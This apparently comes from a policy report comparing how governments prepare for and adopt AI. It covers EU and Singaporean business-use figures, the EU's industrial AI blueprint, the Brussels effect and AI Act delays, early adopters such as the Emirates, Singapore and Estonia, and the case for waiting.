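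Governments can learn more about productivity from figures on business use of AI than from figures on personal use. The EU's Apply AI Strategy of October 2025 reported that 13.5% of European businesses, and 12.6% of small and medium-sized ones, used AI. A later survey by Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that 20% of businesses used it in 2025. Official figures show that use among Singapore's small and medium-sized firms rose from 4.2% in 2023 to 14.5% in 2024. Definitions differ, but Singapore's smaller firms seem to have been only slightly ahead of Europe's, even though its people use AI far more than most Europeans do. Widespread personal use may therefore be a poor guide to whether firms have changed how they work.

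### Europe's 12 to 18 months

On 30 November 2026 Jim Hagemann Snabe, the EU's envoy for industrial AI, gave the European Commission a blueprint that was not due until March. According to B.T.'s *Europa har 12 til 18 måneder til at komme med i AI-kapløbet* (2026), he considers Europe far behind in developing AI but still able to gain a great deal from using it. He said Europe has 12 to 18 months to build momentum if it wants to be among the leaders in responsible industrial AI, which is a narrower claim than the headline of Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026).

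The blueprint counts 59 notable models from the United States in 2025, 35 from China and two from Europe (including Britain), according to *追赶中美只剩12至18个月？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The count presumably assigns models by the nationality of the developer's owner, since Google DeepMind is based in London.

Snabe wants to raise Europe's share of the world's AI computing power from under 5% to 15% by 2030. Because world capacity is also growing, Europe's would have to more than triple. If world capacity only doubled each year for four years, it would grow 16-fold, and Europe's would have to grow about 48-fold. He also wants simpler rules, faster certification and a European company that designs chips. The News International's *EU unveils ‘industrial AI blueprint’ to lead global race* (2026) notes that the blueprint is not binding.

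Snabe chairs the supervisory board of Siemens, which sells automation equipment and software to factories. When the Commission appointed him in June, 41 centre-left members of the European Parliament raised concerns about a conflict of interest (Bertuzzi, 2026, *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions*). He knows a lot about how factories adopt software, but Siemens could profit if governments pushed them to adopt it faster.

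Ding's history gives some reason to doubt the deadline. Earlier general-purpose technologies took decades to spread, and a factory that adopts AI in 2029 should still benefit. The deadline is more plausible if manufacturers are about to commit to American or Chinese systems that would be expensive to replace. Negele and colleagues worry about a similar outcome, in which Europe must choose between deep dependence on foreign AI and falling behind. Officials could check this by asking manufacturers what they plan to buy, how long they would be committed to it, and what switching would cost.

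### Preparing first

A country that prepares early is better protected at home, whatever anyone else does. Its government may also hope for investment, public trust, access to new models and influence over standards.

The clearest gain so far is access to AI models before their release. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested American models this way, although the White House nearly ended the arrangement in September.

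Singapore has had some influence over standards. It published a voluntary framework for governing AI in 2019, and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) drew heavily on that framework for its 2024 guide. Britain hopes its early start will win support for the Manchester Compact. Other countries adopt voluntary guidance more readily than binding rules, partly because they can ignore provisions they dislike.

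The evidence that preparation attracts talent and investment is weaker. London has many AI researchers, but Google DeepMind started there in 2010, long before Britain had an institute to test models. The United Arab Emirates is building one of the world's largest data-centre campuses, but cheap energy, state money and American export licences for chips explain this better than any work on safety.

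Trust is also hard to interpret. About 67% of people in the Emirates trust AI, compared with 32% in the United States, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE extends global lead in AI adoption*. The article partly credits early education programmes, including a summer camp that has run for seven years. These programmes may have helped, but a summer camp probably explains little of a 35-point gap. High trust also isn't always good. A government should want people to trust AI when it is right and doubt it when it is wrong, and a single trust score can't show whether they do.

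### The Brussels effect

The EU hoped that writing the first comprehensive AI law would give it influence far beyond its borders. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term *Brussels effect* for the way EU rules become normal practice elsewhere. Companies may follow the EU's rules everywhere because making one version of a product is cheaper than making several. In 2018, for example, Microsoft extended the main rights in the EU's data protection law to its customers worldwide. Other governments may also copy the EU's rules into their own laws.

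The effect is strongest when a market is too large for companies to abandon and the product is hard to vary by region. The EU's AI Act covers a market that meets the first condition, but only some AI products meet the second. A company usually trains a frontier model once for the whole world, so any tests it runs to satisfy the EU also benefit people in Brazil. By contrast, a company can easily sell hiring software with extra checks in Berlin and without them in Dallas.

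The EU moved early to regulate AI, and in 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed its code of practice for general-purpose models, though Meta refused. Some of the code's safety measures resemble promises that companies had already made at the Seoul summit, so the EU isn't solely responsible for them.

Few governments have copied the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and lending. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, has a similar category. Colorado passed a law on high-risk AI in 2024 but postponed it before it took effect. In September 2026 the G20 countries agreed that each would set its own rules.

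The EU has also had trouble carrying out its AI Act. The Commission proposed the Act in 2021, before ChatGPT, and legislators then had to add rules for general-purpose models. The Act came into force in August 2024, and most rules for high-risk systems were due to apply two years later. But the technical standards that companies needed weren't ready in time, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing those rules to as late as December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices. The Next Web's *Von der Leyen’s AI envoy pick triggers conflict-of-interest backlash* reports critics' view that lobbying by Siemens and others then weakened the Act.

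Because of these delays, a government deciding whether to copy the Act has less evidence of how it works in practice, which is a good reason to wait. The delays don't prove that the rules are bad, and companies may need the time.

### The Emirates, Singapore and Estonia

Small countries with early national programmes are the usual examples of success. The table separates what they have measured from what they have only announced or estimated.

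| Country | Early steps | Measured | Announced or estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | AI minister and national strategy in 2017; AI university in 2019 | 70.1% of working-age people used AI in early 2026 | Up to 335 billion dirhams (about $91 billion) of extra growth |
| Singapore | National strategy in 2019; toolkit for testing AI in 2022 | 63.4% of working-age people used AI; 14.5% of smaller firms did in 2024 | A tripling of AI specialists to 15,000 |
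| Estonia | Computers and internet in schools from the late 1990s; digital identity cards in 2002 | People file nearly all tax returns online | Digital signatures save 2% of national output a year |

Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) attributes the leading countries' high AI use to early investment in digital infrastructure, skills and government use of AI. That is plausible, but Microsoft sells AI to governments and has invested $1.5 billion in G42, an Emirati AI company. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025), also from Microsoft, reports a strong correlation between AI use and national income, so the Emirates and Singapore might have led even without a strategy. Income can't be the whole explanation, because Americans are richer than the French on average and use AI less. A fairer test would compare the Emirates with Qatar or Kuwait, which are also small,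 rich Gulf states but started later.

The measured gains do not include a proven rise in productivity or wages. They also do not show whether these countries could cope with an AI emergency.

Estonia has the longest record, though most of it concerns digital government rather than AI. Its AI Leap programme for schools is still too new to judge. The earlier programmes gave Estonia a population used to online services and public databases that can exchange information, but they also made the country more vulnerable to cyberattacks and security flaws. In 2007, cyberattacks disrupted Estonian banks, newspapers and government websites. In 2017, researchers found a flaw in the chips of about 750,000 identity cards, in a country of 1.3 million people. The government had to suspend the cards' digital functions until people updated them.

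A country with paper records would hardly have noticed either problem. But Estonia got through both, partly because people could update their cards online, and it gained experience that other countries wanted. NATO's centre for research and training in cyber defence opened in Tallinn in 2008. A country that adopts AI early should likewise expect more disruption at first and more knowledge later.

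### The case for waiting

The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron argued in the 1950s that late industrialisers could import the newest machinery and avoid the mistakes of countries that had industrialised earlier. AI may give latecomers an even bigger advantage, because its price falls quickly and companies sell the same model in many countries. A ministry that bought a chatbot on a five-year contract in 2024 would still be paying for it in 2028, when neighbouring countries would have something much better.

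Early adopters can also get stuck with older technology. From 1982 France gave households free Minitel terminals, which let people bank and book train tickets years before the web existed. In 1997 the prime minister, Lionel Jospin, warned that Minitel could hold back newer internet services. The network didn't close until 2012. France benefited from Minitel for years, so starting early wasn't clearly a mistake, but Minitel's success made it harder to replace.

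Waiting works only if someone else goes first and publishes the results. Pupils in the Turkish experiment did worse in exams after using an ordinary chatbot, so schools can now ask for chatbots that give hints instead of answers. If every education ministry had waited, none would know this. Governments could share the work by each running a small trial of a different product and publishing failures as well as successes.

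Waiting is much worse when preparations are slow and a country can't import them. Another government can share its testing software, but it can't lend a trained team for years or pass an emergency law for a neighbour. A small country could reasonably wait a year or two before buying classroom chatbots or copying the EU's high-risk rules, and spend that time hiring people who can judge how well the chatbots and rules worked elsewhere.
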